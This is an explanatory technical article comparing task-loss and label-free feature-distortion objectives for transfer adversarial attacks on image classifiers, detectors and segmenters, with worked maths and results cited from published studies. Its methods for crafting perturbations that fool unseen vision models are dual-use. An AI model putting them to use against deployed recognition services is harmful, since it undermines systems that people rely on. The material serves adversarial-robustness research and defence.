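# Task-specific and label-free surrogates for transfer attacks: how well does maximising one model's loss carry over to other tasks?

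## Transfer attacks, surrogate models and the two kinds of objective

A transfer attack is a way to make a machine-learning model fail without access to that model. The attacker uses a second model that they do have, called the surrogate, to slightly alter an input, usually an image. They then give the altered input to the first model, called the target model, and hope that the two models share a weakness.

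An adversarial example is an input changed slightly, within a fixed limit, so that a model gets it wrong. *Intriguing properties of neural networks* (Szegedy, Zaremba and colleagues, 2013) introduced the term and reported that these examples can transfer, meaning that they also fool models they weren't made for. In one of its tests on handwritten digits, a second network misclassified 20.3% of the images distorted to fool a first small network. The second network made no errors on images with random noise of a larger average size, so the errors came from the particular pattern of the change rather than its size alone.

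The fixed limit is the perturbation budget, which papers write as ε. It usually limits how far each pixel value may move on the scale from 0 to 255. Under a budget of 8, a pixel with the value 120 may take any value from 112 to 128. Budgets of 8 and 16 are common, and papers that rescale pixel values to the range 0 to 1 write them as 8/255 and 16/255.

A white-box attacker can read the target model's weights and compute its gradients, which measure how a small change in each pixel affects the model's error. A black-box attacker can do neither. Some black-box attackers send the target many queries and learn from the replies, but a transfer attacker does not need to send any. *Measuring the Transferability of Adversarial Examples* (2019) describes a strict "one-shot" setting, in which the attacker gets no feedback from the remote system and so cannot revise the image.

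Suppose someone wants to post a photograph of a dog on a website that runs an unknown object detector on every upload. They download a public image classifier, alter the photograph until the classifier no longer labels it "dog", and upload the result. The attack works if the website's detector also misses or mislabels the dog. *Delving into Transferable Adversarial Examples and Black-box Attacks* (2016) reports a similar trial on Clarifai.com, a commercial image-recognition service that has its own set of labels and doesn't disclose its models or training data. The service also mislabelled most of the images altered using VGG-16, a public classifier.

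Those attacks were untargeted, meaning that any wrong answer would do. A "targeted" attack aims at one chosen wrong answer; the term does not refer to the target model. Targeted attacks are much harder to transfer. The same study made targeted images using several surrogates at once, and 18% of them received a label close in meaning to the chosen one.

Even untargeted transfer is usually partial. Wang, Ge and colleagues (2026), in *Devling into Adversarial Transferability on Image Classification*, ran a basic iterative attack on ResNet-50, a standard classifier, with a budget of 16. The resulting images fooled ResNet-50 99.6% of the time, VGG-16 36.5% of the time, and a vision transformer, which has a very different architecture, only 7.5% of the time.

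### Encoders, heads and task scores

Most vision networks divide into an encoder and a head. The encoder turns the pixels into features, which are arrays of numbers describing the image's content, and the head turns those features into an answer. The boundary between them is partly a matter of choice, because an attacker can cut a classifier such as VGG-16 at any intermediate layer and treat everything before the cut as an encoder.

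The head depends on the task, and so does the score:

- Classification gives the whole image one label. The usual score is accuracy, though attack papers often report the success rate, the share of adversarial examples that the model gets wrong.
- Detection draws a box around each object and names it. The score is mean average precision (mAP), which rewards finding the objects without raising false alarms. A variant, AP50, accepts a box if its overlap with the true box is at least half of the area that the two boxes cover together.
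- Segmentation labels every pixel. The score is mean intersection over union (mIoU): for each class, the area where prediction and truth agree, divided by the area that either of them covers, averaged over the classes.
- Captioning describes the image in a sentence. BLEU and CIDEr both measure how far the wording overlaps with captions that people wrote, and CIDEr gives more weight to distinctive phrases.
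- Visual question answering takes an image and a question about it, and its score is the accuracy of the answers.

A stronger attack raises the success rate and lowers every other score. Raw drops in score are hard to compare between tasks because the scales differ. To compare tasks, *As Firm As Their Foundations* (Hu, Gu and colleagues, 2024) therefore divides each model's score under attack by its score on clean images.

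### Projected gradient descent

The standard procedure for finding a perturbation is projected gradient descent (PGD). Mądry, Makelov and colleagues (2017), in *Towards Deep Learning Models Resistant to Adversarial Attacks*, treat an attack as a search, among all images within the budget, for the one with the highest loss. The loss is the error measure that training tries to reduce. Training changes the weights to lower it, whereas an attack leaves the weights alone and changes the pixels to raise it. With J for the quantity that the attacker wants to increase, the steps are these:

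1. Start from the clean image x, or from a random point within the budget around it.
2. Feed the current image x' to the surrogate and compute J.
3. Compute the gradient of J with respect to every pixel.
4. Move each pixel by a small fixed step α, up if its gradient is positive and down if it is negative.
5. Clip the result, so that any pixel that has moved further than ε from its original value goes back to the limit.
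6. Return to step 2 until the planned number of steps is complete.

As a formula, one round is

x' ← clip( x' + α · sign(∇J(x')) )

In *Adversarial Machine Learning at Scale* (2016), Kurakin, Goodfellow and Bengio used a version that starts at the clean image and moves each pixel by 1 per step. They set the number of steps to the smaller of ε + 4 and 1.25ε, which gives 10 steps for a budget of 8 and 20 for a budget of 16. This version, called the basic iterative method or I-FGSM, extends the fast gradient sign method (FGSM) from *Explaining and Harnessing Adversarial Examples* (2014), which uses the whole budget in a single step.

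PGD is good at finding perturbations that raise a model's loss. On two small image datasets, Mądry and colleagues restarted it from 100,000 random points around the same image and found that the final losses clustered tightly, with no outliers. But the perturbations that produced those losses were far apart, at angles close to 90 degrees to one another. Many different perturbations are therefore about equally bad for a surrogate, and its loss does little to distinguish the ones that would also fool another model. If a transfer attack fails, a weak optimiser is probably not the cause, so it makes sense to look at the attacker's choice of objective.

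### Two objectives for the same procedure

Nothing in PGD dictates the choice of J. The conventional choice is the surrogate's own task loss:

maximise L( head(encoder(x')), y )

y is the correct answer and L is the loss for the surrogate's task. For classification, L is usually cross-entropy, the negative natural logarithm of the probability that the model gives to the correct label. If that probability falls from 0.9 to 0.01, the loss rises from about 0.1 to 4.6. A detector's loss measures errors in both the labels and the positions of its boxes, and a segmenter's loss adds up errors over pixels. An attack that maximises L is a task-loss attack, which some papers call task-specific or output-level.

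The alternative ignores the answer and disturbs the features:

maximise distance( encoder(x'), encoder(x) )

Feature distortion is the distance between the features of the clean image and those of the altered one. A label-free feature attack, also called a task-agnostic or cross-task attack, increases this distance. It needs no head, task loss or label, because it uses the clean image's features as the reference. Published versions differ in which layers they use and how they measure the distortion, and a few replace the distance with another property of the features, such as their spread.

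The random start in step 1 matters more for this objective. At the clean image, feature distortion is at its minimum of zero, so a smooth measure such as squared distance has zero gradient there and PGD would have no direction to move in. Adding a little random noise at the start avoids this.

The attacker wants to cause errors in the target model, and both objectives are proxies for that. Hu and colleagues argue that a task-loss attack may transfer poorly to other tasks because it depends on one task's loss function, and that attacking features is better because many models rely on similar ones. This is a reason to expect a difference, but only experiments can show how large it is. The two objectives can also be combined. A 2018 attack by Zhou and colleagues added feature distance to an ordinary classification loss. Gu, Jia and colleagues (2023), in *A Survey on Transferability of Adversarial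 Examples Across Deep Neural Networks*, credit that attack with first showing that feature distance helps transfer between models.

### Momentum and random transformations

Several additions to PGD improve transfer whatever the objective. One is momentum, used in MI-FGSM, which replaces the current gradient with a running sum of the gradients so far, each scaled to the same size. *Boosting Adversarial Attacks with Momentum* (Dong, Liao and colleagues, 2017) introduced it to steady the direction of the steps and help the search escape poor local maxima.

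The diverse inputs method (DIM) randomly resizes and pads the image before some gradient computations, so that the perturbation cannot depend on one exact layout of pixels. In *Improving Transferability of Adversarial Examples with Input Diversity*, Xie, Zhang and colleagues (2018) compared it with momentum on 5,000 images that every network in the test classified correctly. They used a budget of 15 and made all the adversarial examples on the Inception-v3 classifier. The table gives success rates in per cent.

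| Attack | Inception-v3 (surrogate) | Inception-v4 | ResNet-152 |
|---|---|---|---|
| One large step (FGSM) | 64.6 | 23.5 | 21.7 |
| Many small steps (I-FGSM) | 99.9 | 14.8 | 8.9 |
| I-FGSM with random resizing and padding | 99.9 | 35.5 | 21.4 |
| I-FGSM with momentum | 99.9 | 36.6 | 27.5 |
| I-FGSM with both | 99.9 | 63.9 | 47.9 |

Every row maximises the same cross-entropy loss on the same surrogate, yet the success rate on Inception-v4 more than quadruples between the second row and the last. Comparing two objectives is therefore of little use unless both attacks have the same additions and a similar number of steps. Comparing figures from separate papers is risky for the same reason. Dong and colleagues reported 22.8% for plain I-FGSM from Inception-v3 to Inception-v4, while the figure in the table is 14.8%.

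Definitions of success also vary. Gu and colleagues define the fooling rate over only the images that already fooled the surrogate. By that measure, the single-step attack's 23.5% could be as high as 36%, while the other rows would hardly change.

The translation-invariant attack (TI) looks for a perturbation that also works on slightly shifted copies of the image. Dong, Pang and colleagues (2019) showed in *Evading Defenses to Transferable Adversarial Examples by Translation-Invariant Attacks* that smoothing a single gradient with a fixed kernel gives nearly the same result as computing one for each copy, which would take 441 gradients for shifts of up to 10 pixels. TI helps mainly against defended models. When Wang and colleagues added it to momentum, success against VGG-16 stayed at 57.9%, but success against DiffPure, a defence that tries to clean the image first, rose from 13.3% to 32.3%.

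These additions do not always help. *The Scissors Effect* (2026) reports that random resizing can hurt transfer when the surrogate is robust to adversarial examples.

### Three meanings of "needs labels"

People often describe feature attacks as working "without labels". The phrase can refer to the labels the attack needs, the labels used to train the surrogate, or the target model's task, and these three vary independently.

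The attack itself needs a label only if y appears in its objective, and even then the label does not have to be the true one. Kurakin and colleagues recommend using the surrogate's most likely prediction instead. They did so because models trained on single-step adversarial examples had learned to infer the true label from the perturbation, but the substitution also helps an attacker whose images are unlabelled. Their ordinary Inception-v3 classified 78.4% of clean images correctly, and for those images the attack is unchanged because the prediction matches the true label. The attacker still needs a surrogate with a working head.

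Kurakin and colleagues also mention a version that uses no single label and instead makes the surrogate's predicted probabilities for the altered image differ as much as possible from those for the clean one. This resembles a feature attack in measuring a distance from the clean image, but it measures that distance after the head, where only differences that affect the surrogate's predictions count.

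An attack's objective is separate from its surrogate's training. A label-free attack can use VGG-16, which learned its features from labelled photographs, because disturbing those features requires no label. Hu and colleagues ran their label-free attack on encoders trained to classify and on encoders of the same architecture from CLIP, a model trained to match images with captions. The perturbations made with the CLIP encoders transferred much better. Only the surrogate's training changed in that comparison, so a good result for a label-free attack on CLIP may be due as much to CLIP as to the objective.

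Early work assumed that the surrogate and target performed the same task. *Transferability in Machine Learning* (2016) describes a usable substitute as a model with known parameters that "solves the same classification problem". A label-free attack does not require the tasks to match, but it still works only if the surrogate's features resemble the target's. A task-loss attacker can also ignore the requirement by maximising a classifier's loss and sending the resulting image to a detector. How much of the attack's effect carries over to the detector is an open question.

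### How far the target is from the surrogate

Transfer generally becomes harder as the target moves away from the surrogate, and the experiments fall roughly into three levels of difficulty:

- Same task, another model. Both models sort photographs into the same classes but differ in architecture or in their starting weights.
- Other classes or data. Both models classify, but the surrogate learned everyday objects and the target learned, say, bird species or medical scans.
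- Another task. The surrogate classifies, and the target detects, segments, writes captions or answers questions.

Szegedy and colleagues had already tested the first level and a mild form of the second, in which two networks were trained to recognise the same digits using separate halves of a dataset. Wang and colleagues use a similar scale of cross-model, cross-dataset and cross-domain transfer. They call cross-domain transfer the most challenging because both the task and the meaning of the content can change. Separating these changes is useful here because a detector and a classifier, which perform different tasks, may well work on the same kind of street photograph.

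A shared encoder can reverse this order. Hu and colleagues assume that the attacker cannot query the target or read its weights, but they allow the surrogate and the target to share parts. Many developers build a detector or a captioning system by adding a new head to a public encoder. If they leave the encoder unchanged, anyone who downloads it has white-box access to most of the target, and an attack on another task may be easier than an attack on an unrelated model for the same task.

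## What a task's loss gradient reaches and what it misses

PGD follows the gradient of its objective, so the gradient determines what kind of damage an attack optimises for. For a classifier with a linear head, the loss gradient has a short formula that shows what a task-loss attack can and cannot target.

### The gradient of a classifier's loss

A linear head multiplies the features by a table of weights. If z is the list of features and there are C classes, the head is a table W with one row per class, and the class scores are Wz. The softmax function turns the scores into probabilities by taking the exponential of each score and dividing by their total. With s₁ to s_C for the scores, the cross-entropy loss is

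L = log( exp(s₁) + … + exp(s_C) ) − s(correct class)

The chain rule then gives the gradient in three steps:

1. From the loss to the scores. The gradient is p − y, where p lists the predicted probabilities and y has a 1 for the correct class and a 0 for every other class.
2. From the scores to the features. Multiplying by the head's weights gives Wᵀ(p − y), where ᵀ swaps a table's rows and columns.
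3. From the features to the pixels. The encoder's Jacobian, J, records how fast each feature changes with each pixel. Multiplying by Jᵀ gives the gradient that PGD uses:

∇L = JᵀWᵀ(p − y)

Suppose a classifier looks at a dog and gives "dog" a probability of 0.7, "cat" 0.2 and "fox" 0.1. Then p − y is (−0.3, 0.2, 0.1), and the gradient with respect to the features is

0.2 × (cat row − dog row) + 0.1 × (fox row − dog row)

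The attack pushes the features away from the weights for "dog" and towards the weights for each other class, in proportion to the probability the classifier already assigns to that class.

The entries of p − y add up to zero, so the gradient combines only differences between rows of W, and with C classes at most C − 1 of these differences are independent. A ResNet-18 classifier with ten classes has 512 features before its head, but its loss gradient with respect to them lies in a subspace of at most nine dimensions. For a ResNet-50 with 1,000 classes, the limit is 999 dimensions out of 2,048. A feature change at right angles to all the row differences adds the same amount to every class score, so the probabilities and the loss stay the same. A detector built on the same features might still depend heavily on that change.

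A classifier's loss gradient can miss information about position. ResNet classifiers average each feature over the whole image before applying the head. For the usual 224-pixel images, ResNet-50 averages over a 7 by 7 grid, so the loss gradient for each feature is the same at all 49 positions. A perturbation that raised a feature on the left of the grid and lowered it equally on the right would not change the classifier's answer, but it could easily mislead a detector, which has to locate objects.

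The limit applies to what the attack tries to change. Other features may change as a side effect, because one pixel usually affects many features. A step along the gradient changes the features by an amount proportional to JJᵀWᵀ(p − y), and the factor JJᵀ generally turns the change away from the directions in W. PGD also keeps only the sign of each pixel's gradient, which alters the direction again. These side effects can damage another task, but the attack does not optimise for them.

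The count of C − 1 directions also applies only to a linear head that gives one answer per image. With a non-linear head, the head's Jacobian replaces W and changes from step to step, so the attack can push along more directions over its course. A segmenter has class scores for every pixel, so its loss can reach far more directions than a classifier's.

### Gradient alignment

The damage that one model's gradient does to another depends on the angle between their gradients. Demontis, Melis and colleagues (2018), in *Why Do Adversarial Attacks Transfer?*, derived this by treating the target's loss as a straight line near the clean image. They considered an L2 budget, which limits the overall length of the change rather than the movement of each pixel. An attacker who uses the whole budget ε along the surrogate's gradient raises the target's loss by about

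ε × (length of the target's gradient) × cos θ

where θ is the angle between the two gradients. A white-box attacker follows the target's own gradient, so the angle is zero and the cosine is 1. The cosine, which the paper calls gradient alignment, is therefore the share of the white-box damage that survives the transfer. At zero the attack does nothing to first order, and below zero it improves the target's answer.

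Under the usual per-pixel budget, the attacker moves every pixel by ε, so only the signs of the surrogate's gradient matter. The target's loss rises by ε times a sum over the entries of its own gradient, where each entry's absolute value is added if the surrogate's sign agrees and subtracted if it disagrees.

The two models don't need to share a task for this calculation. Each gradient is computed from its own model's loss and correct answer, and both only have to be taken with respect to the same pixels. The paper's experiments are narrower. In one, Demontis and colleagues trained surrogates and targets on separate sets of 5,900 handwritten digits to tell 8s from 9s. The models included support vector machines, logistic regression and small neural networks. Attacks kept more of their white-box effect when the surrogate's and target's gradients were better aligned, and the correlation was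 statistically significant.

Demontis and colleagues call alignment only a relative measure, because the damage also depends on the length of the target's gradient. Even a perfectly aligned surrogate does little harm to a target whose loss barely changes when the pixels change. An attacker can't compute alignment without access to the target, so it is more useful for explaining transfer than for planning an attack.

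*Shared Vulnerabilities in Robustness-Optimized Defenses* (2026) found the same pattern in classifiers trained on adversarial examples. It measured how similar pairs of classifiers were in the parts of the input to which they remained sensitive. The similarity was near zero when at least one classifier had ordinary training and consistently positive when both had adversarial training. Plain PGD transferred weakly in the first case and better in the second.

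*Uncovering the Connections Between Adversarial Transferability and Knowledge Transferability* (Liang, Zhang and colleagues, 2020) uses a related ratio that suits models with different outputs. It divides the change that a transferred attack causes in a model's output by the change that a white-box attack on that model causes. The researchers made perturbations on a ResNet-18 trained on STL-10 and applied them to five networks trained on CIFAR-10; both datasets contain small photographs. The ratio was 0.54 for a ResNet-18 and 0.61 for a ResNet-50, but no more than 0.35 for three simpler networks. The two ResNets also reached about 77% accuracy when the researchers reused them for STL-10, compared with 55% or less for the others. This fits the idea that networks whose features suit both tasks are sensitive to similar changes. But the perturbations came from a ResNet, so a shared architecture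 could explain much of the result.

Gradient alignment at the clean image is only a first-order guide to transfer. If a model's gradient changes by at most β per unit of movement, the straight-line estimate of its loss can be wrong by up to βε²/2 for a perturbation of size ε. *TRS* (2021) shows that two classifiers can have almost the same decision boundary even if their gradients are at right angles almost everywhere, so right angles alone do not guarantee low transfer. The guarantee holds when both models are also smooth, meaning that β is small. An attack with many steps can depart further from the estimate, partly because it can overfit to its surrogate.

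### Two tasks on one encoder

A small example shows how the two objectives can differ. An image has two pixels, x1 and x2, and the encoder turns them into the features z = (x1, 3·x2). Two tasks use these features:

- Task A's score is z1, which equals x1.
- Task B's score is 0.6·z1 + 0.8·z2, which equals 0.6·x1 + 2.4·x2.

A high score means a correct answer, so the attacker wants to lower it. The budget is an L2 length of 1.

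| Attack | Change in (x1, x2) | Change in A's score | Change in B's score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lower A's score | (−1, 0) | −1 | −0.6 |
| Lower B's score | (−0.24, −0.97) | −0.24 | −2.47 |
| Maximise feature distortion | (0, 1) or (0, −1) | 0 | +2.4 or −2.4 |

The gradient of A's score is (1, 0) and the gradient of B's is (0.6, 2.4). Their cosine is 0.24, so an attack transferred in either direction does 24% of the white-box damage. That is 0.6 out of 2.47 for B and 0.24 out of 1 for A.

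B's main weakness is x2, but A's head gives no weight to z2, so A's gradient contains no information about x2. More steps or a better optimiser would not help the attack on A find this weakness. The small transfer comes from x1, which both tasks use. If B gave z1 a weight of −0.6 instead, attacking A would raise B's score by 0.6, so a task-loss attack can accidentally help another task.

An attacker maximising feature distortion puts the entire budget into x2, because the squared distortion is the square of x1's change plus nine times the square of x2's change. This shifts B's score 97% as much as B's own attack does, without using B's head or a label.

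This attack has two weaknesses. It may shift B's score in the wrong direction, and it has no effect on A.

### An uncontrolled sign

Khrulkov and Oseledets (2017), in *Art of singular vectors and universal adversarial perturbations*, explain why the direction is arbitrary. For a small change δ in the pixels, the features change by about Jδ. The δ of a given length that makes Jδ largest is the top singular vector of J, and reversing it distorts the features by the same amount.

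They find it with the power method, which starts from an arbitrary change and repeatedly multiplies it by JᵀJ. In the example, each multiplication leaves the x1 part alone and makes the x2 part nine times larger. Starting from (0.1, 0.01), three rounds give (0.1, 7.29), which the attacker then scales down to fit the budget. Starting from (0.1, −0.01) gives (0.1, −7.29). The sign of the initial change in x2 therefore determines whether B's score goes up or down. Similarly, when PGD maximises feature distortion, its random start determines the sign. For a per-pixel budget, the power method also takes the sign of the distortion's gradient, so it is almost the same as PGD with a step as large as the whole budget.

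The problem is worst for a task with two possible answers. With more classes, the correct class has to score higher than every other class. Suppose for simplicity that a large change in the features shifts each class score by a random amount, independently and with the same distribution. The correct class then gets the most favourable shift half the time with two classes, but only one time in ten with ten classes. Otherwise at least one wrong class gains on it. Whether that class overtakes the correct one depends on the size of the shifts and the correct class's original lead.

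### A missed task

The attack misses task A because it uses only the direction in which the features are most sensitive. Liang and colleagues note that such an attack gives no information about the other directions, and they define further attacks at right angles to those already found. In the example, the next direction is x1, which changes A's score by 1 and B's by 0.6.

The type of budget also matters. If each pixel could move by 1 independently, the distortion would be largest when both pixels moved fully. A's score would change by 1 in either direction, and B's by 1.8 or 3, so the attack would no longer miss A. In a real encoder, though, each pixel affects many features, so moving one feature as far as possible usually means moving another less. An attacker with a per-pixel budget therefore still has to favour some features over others.

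### A bound on the damage to any linear head

The example suggests that large feature distortion is a threat to many tasks at once. Nern, Georgi and colleagues (2022), in *On Transfer of Adversarial Robustness from Pretraining to Downstream Tasks*, proved a general version for any task with a linear head and a loss that can't change arbitrarily fast:

increase in loss ≤ K × (size of the head's weights) × (feature distortion)

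K is a constant that depends on the loss function. For softmax cross-entropy, K is 2 and the size of the head is the length of its longest row of weights. The right-hand side depends on the task only through K and the size of the head.

This upper limit on the damage is the best theoretical argument for label-free attacks, but it does not guarantee any damage. It is more useful to a defender, who can conclude that if no allowed perturbation moves the features far, no linear head with moderate weights will suffer much. An attacker learns only that damage requires distorting the features. In the two tasks above, both heads have a length of 1 and the largest distortion is 3, so neither score can change by more than 3. The actual changes are 2.4 for B and 0 for A.

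The same paper gives a minimum distance that the features must move to change a classification. It is the smallest value, across the other classes, of the gap between that class's score and the predicted class's score, divided by the length of the difference between their rows in W. This applies to every attack on the pixels, so a successful task-loss attack must also move the features at least this far. It can succeed with much less distortion than an attack that ignores the head, though, because it moves the features in a direction that the head uses.

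Nern and colleagues tested the bound on encoders adversarially trained on CIFAR-100 or ImageNet, adding linear heads for three other image datasets. They computed both sides of the bound, measuring the increase in loss with a task-loss attack and the distortion with a feature attack. They divided the increase in loss by K and the size of the head to make the numbers comparable.

| Encoder's training data | Head's task | Scaled increase in loss | Largest feature distortion |
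|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-100 | CIFAR-10 | 0.08 | 0.98 |
| CIFAR-100 | Fashion-MNIST | 0.09 | 2.11 |
| CIFAR-100 | Intel Image | 0.08 | 1.05 |
| ImageNet | CIFAR-10 | 1.11 | 15.7 |
| ImageNet | Fashion-MNIST | 2.33 | 53.2 |
| ImageNet | Intel Image | 0.05 | 2.75 |

The bound held in all six cases, but the distortion was between 12 and 55 times the scaled increase in loss. The two tended to rise together, particularly for the ImageNet encoder, which is some evidence that distortion indicates how vulnerable a task is. This doesn't show how much damage the most distorting perturbation would do, because the increases in loss came from a different attack.

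### Feature distance depends on scale

The best theoretical case for the task loss is that it does not depend on how a network happens to represent its features. Suppose someone rewrites the example's encoder so that the features are (3·x1, x2) instead of (x1, 3·x2), and adjusts the heads to compensate:

- Task A's score is now z1/3, which still equals x1.
- Task B's score is now 0.2·z1 + 2.4·z2, which still equals 0.6·x1 + 2.4·x2.

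Both tasks' outputs and pixel gradients are the same as before for every image, so the task-loss attacks in the table do not change. But the most distorting change is now a move of 1 in x1, which shifts A's score by 1 and B's by only 0.6. Before the rewrite, the label-free attack nearly matched B's own attack and missed A. Now it is as strong as A's own attack, apart from the uncertain sign, and does a quarter of the possible damage to B.

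Any reversible linear change M to the features, with a compensating change to the head, leaves the task-loss gradient the same but can change feature distortion. The features become Mz and the head becomes WM⁻¹, so M cancels in the gradient, which remains JᵀWᵀ(p − y). Feature distortion becomes the length of MJδ, where M doesn't cancel because the objective doesn't include the head.

Real networks have this freedom too. Many use ReLU, which replaces negative values with zero. In such a network, tripling the weights and bias leading into a feature and dividing the weights leading out of it by three leaves every output unchanged. Normalisation layers and penalties on large weights restrict these scales during training, so they are not entirely random. Features that matter for many tasks may also vary widely, which would make scale a useful guide, but the definition of feature distance does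 not ensure this.

Khrulkov and Oseledets found that distances at different layers are poor guides to damage. For each of several layers, they used 64 images to compute a single perturbation that would distort that layer's features on any image, with a budget of 10. They then counted how many of 50,000 ImageNet images received a different label. These are the results for VGG-16:

| Layer | Distortion per unit of perturbation (singular value) | Labels changed |
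|---|---|---|
| Block 2, pooling | 1,166 | 52% |
| Block 3, first convolution | 2,200 | 39% |
| Block 3, second convolution | 3,147 | 50% |
| Block 3, third convolution | 6,283 | 50% |

The last layer's features moved more than five times as far as the first's, yet slightly fewer labels changed, so choosing the layer with the largest distance would not have given the best attack. Layers differ in much more than scale, so this is only indirect evidence for the rescaling argument. Between networks, the researchers did see a rough relationship between singular values and effectiveness. ResNet-50 had much smaller singular values than the VGG networks, and its perturbations were also less effective.

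An attacker can remove some of the dependence on scale by using cosine distance, which doesn't depend on the overall size of the features but still changes if a single feature is tripled. Dividing each feature by its standard deviation over clean images cancels the rescaling of single features too, but it can also discard the information that made the attack work. If x1 and x2 vary equally over clean images, both versions of the example have the same standardised features. Every change of a given length then produces the same distortion, so maximising distortion no longer favours x2.

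### Changes to activations and changes to pixels

*Understanding Adversarial Transfer* (Gupta, Schaeffer and colleagues, 2025) argues that attacks on a model's input can transfer, while attacks on its internal representation do not unless the two models' representations are geometrically aligned. The paper's "representation-space" attack adds a perturbation directly to the activations inside the network. A label-free feature attack changes the pixels and uses the features only to decide how, so the paper's result is weaker evidence against feature attacks than it may appear.

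The proof uses two networks that compute the same function. The first turns an image into features φ(x) and multiplies them by a head w. The second has features Q⁻¹φ(x) and a head Qᵀw, where Q is any invertible linear transformation. Q cancels, so the outputs are equal for every image, and any change to the pixels harms both networks equally.

If we add a change d to the features instead, the first network's output changes by w·d and the second's by w·(Qd). These changes usually differ, because the same list of numbers has a different meaning in each network's features.

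To see how different they are, Gupta and colleagues let Q be a random rotation, possibly with a reflection, and choose the d that does the most harm to the first network for a given L2 length. This d points along w. The transfer ratio, R, is the harm to the second network divided by the harm to the first, and it equals the cosine of the angle between w and Qw. With H features, R has these properties:

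- Its average is 0 and its variance is 1/H.
- It is positive half the time, so the attack is as likely to help the second network as to harm it.
- For at least two features, the probability that it equals exactly 1 is zero.
- The probability that its size is at least t is no more than 2·exp(−(H − 1)t²/2).

With the 512 features of a ResNet-18, R is typically about 0.04 in magnitude. The chance that the second network receives even a fifth of the effect, in either direction, is below one in 10,000.

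The researchers trained ten ResNet-18 classifiers on CIFAR-10, which differed only in their random seeds and had about 95% accuracy. They took 20 images from one class and looked for a single perturbation that would make the classifiers assign all of them to another chosen class. They optimised the perturbation on one, three, five or seven classifiers at a time and tested it on the others. In one version they added it to the pixels, and in the others to the activations at layer 1, 5, 7 or 9.

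The pixel perturbations worked about as well on the other classifiers as on the ones used to make them, or slightly less well. The activation perturbations worked on the original classifiers but mostly failed on the others. Larger budgets made them stronger on the original classifiers but did not improve transfer, and neither did using more classifiers to make them. Only perturbations at layer 1 sometimes transferred somewhat, perhaps because the networks' features have not yet diverged much there. A later version of the paper, *Understanding Adversarial Transfer Across Modalities*, reports the same failure with ImageNet classifiers.

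The pixel attacks used budgets from 0.25 to 1.0. If pixel values run from 0 to 1, even the smallest budget is about eight times the common 8/255. The attacks' success is therefore not directly comparable with results at normal budgets.

Gupta and colleagues varied where the perturbation went, but both kinds of attack had the same objective, the probability of the chosen wrong class. In a comparison of task-loss and feature attacks, both attacks change pixels and only the objective differs.

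Their own theorem favours feature attacks in its idealised setting. Both networks give the same output for any image, so a feature attack on the first network transfers perfectly to the second. If Q is a rotation, it also leaves distances between features unchanged, so a feature attack on either network would look for the same perturbation. If Q stretches some features, as in the rescaling example, feature attacks on the two networks may produce different perturbations, but each perturbation still harms both networks equally.

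Khrulkov and Oseledets, for example, computed perturbations from one network's hidden features, added them to the pixels and tested them on networks with other architectures. The perturbations transferred reasonably well, and in some cases a perturbation computed from another network changed more of a network's labels than the one computed from that network itself.

Real surrogates and targets do not compute the same function, and Gupta and colleagues acknowledge that the two may differ by more than a rotation. A feature attack then transfers only if the pixel changes that distort the surrogate's features also distort the target's, in directions the target's head uses. Neither the theorem nor the ResNet-18 experiment measures how often that happens.

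## Same task, different model: overfitting to one classifier

The simplest test of the two objectives keeps the task fixed and changes only the model. The surrogate and the target sort photographs into the same 1,000 ImageNet classes, so the surrogate's loss already measures the kind of error the attacker wants. If a label-free attack still does more damage, a difference between tasks can't be the reason.

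Naseer, Khan and colleagues (2018) ran this test in *Task-generalizable Adversarial Attack based on Perceptual Metric* with a label-free attack, the Neural Representation Distortion Method (NRDM). They designed NRDM to work on detectors and segmenters as well, but compared it with task-loss attacks on classifiers.

### The Neural Representation Distortion Method

NRDM's surrogate is VGG-16 up to conv3.3, the seventh of its 13 convolutional layers. It follows the PGD procedure, but increases the L2 distance between the conv3.3 features of the altered and clean images. It runs for 100 steps, and each step moves every pixel by the whole budget before clipping.

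NRDM starts from a randomly perturbed image because the gradient of the feature distortion is zero at the clean image. Any small change would solve this, but Naseer and colleagues chose noise because a fixed transformation could bias the attack in one direction.

In a second paper, *A Self-supervised Approach for Adversarial Robustness* (2020), Naseer, Khan and colleagues reran the attack under the name SSP and compared layers of VGG. Perturbations from conv3.3 transferred best. The researchers attribute this to the first layers responding to simple patterns and the last ones being too closely tied to the surrogate's labels. Distorting several layers at once took much more computation and hardly helped. They measured transfer in these comparisons on Inception-v3, which was also a target in their main results, so the choice of layer may make the attack look slightly stronger than it is.

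VGG features gave better transfer than those of AlexNet, SqueezeNet or an ordinary ResNet-50. Naseer and colleagues had reported in 2018 that ResNet and Inception networks "do not offer enough distortion" within the budget. This agrees with Khrulkov and Oseledets, who found much smaller singular values in ResNet-50 than in the VGG networks.

### Why ten steps can transfer worse than one

The idea for NRDM came from a weakness in iterated FGSM, which fooled the surrogate more often than single-step FGSM did but transferred less well to another model. Naseer and colleagues used 1,000 ImageNet photographs, a budget of 16 and Inception-v3 as the surrogate. Ten steps of iterated FGSM reduced Inception-v3's accuracy to 0.0%, compared with 22.0% after a single large step. But Inception-v4, which classified 97.7% of the clean images correctly, still scored 82.0% on the ten-step images, compared with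 62.5% on the single-step ones.

As the researchers then increased the number of steps, Inception-v4's accuracy rose and the average feature distortion fell. With momentum, distortion stayed high. They concluded that iterated FGSM overfits to the surrogate by finding changes that fool that network without disturbing its features much, and that an attack should therefore maximise feature distortion directly.

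The gradient formula for a linear head suggests how such overfitting can happen. Early in an attack, the gradient pushes the features towards every wrong class to which the surrogate assigns noticeable probability. Once a single wrong class has nearly all the probability, p − y is close to 1 for that class, −1 for the correct class and 0 for the others. Further steps only make the surrogate more confident in that wrong class, and they may undo distortion in other directions.

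Part of the effect may simply come from the size of the perturbation. Naseer and colleagues set the step size to the perturbation limit divided by the number of steps, so attacks with more steps took smaller ones. With ten steps of 1.6, a pixel reaches the limit of 16 only if its gradient has the same sign at every step. A single step of 16 moves almost every pixel to the limit. Momentum makes the signs more consistent, which makes the perturbation larger.

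*Towards Good Practices in Evaluating Transfer Adversarial Attacks* (Zhao, Zhang and colleagues, 2022) compares 23 attacks on 5,000 ImageNet photographs with a budget of 16. Its image-quality scores imply a typical change of about 10 levels per pixel for PGD and nearly 15 for PGD with momentum. Momentum raised success against DenseNet-121, another standard classifier, from 79.6% to 85.7%. Random resizing and padding raised it to 99.0% while leaving the typical change at about 10. So even with the same objective, a perturbation's direction can matter far more than its size.

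The pattern has held up in later work. In the 2026 benchmark by Wang and colleagues, which uses ResNet-50 as the surrogate, iterated FGSM fooled the surrogate about twice as often as single-step FGSM. But averaged over the other 12 models and defences in their table, the iterated version succeeded 21.7% of the time, compared with 28.7% for the single-step version.

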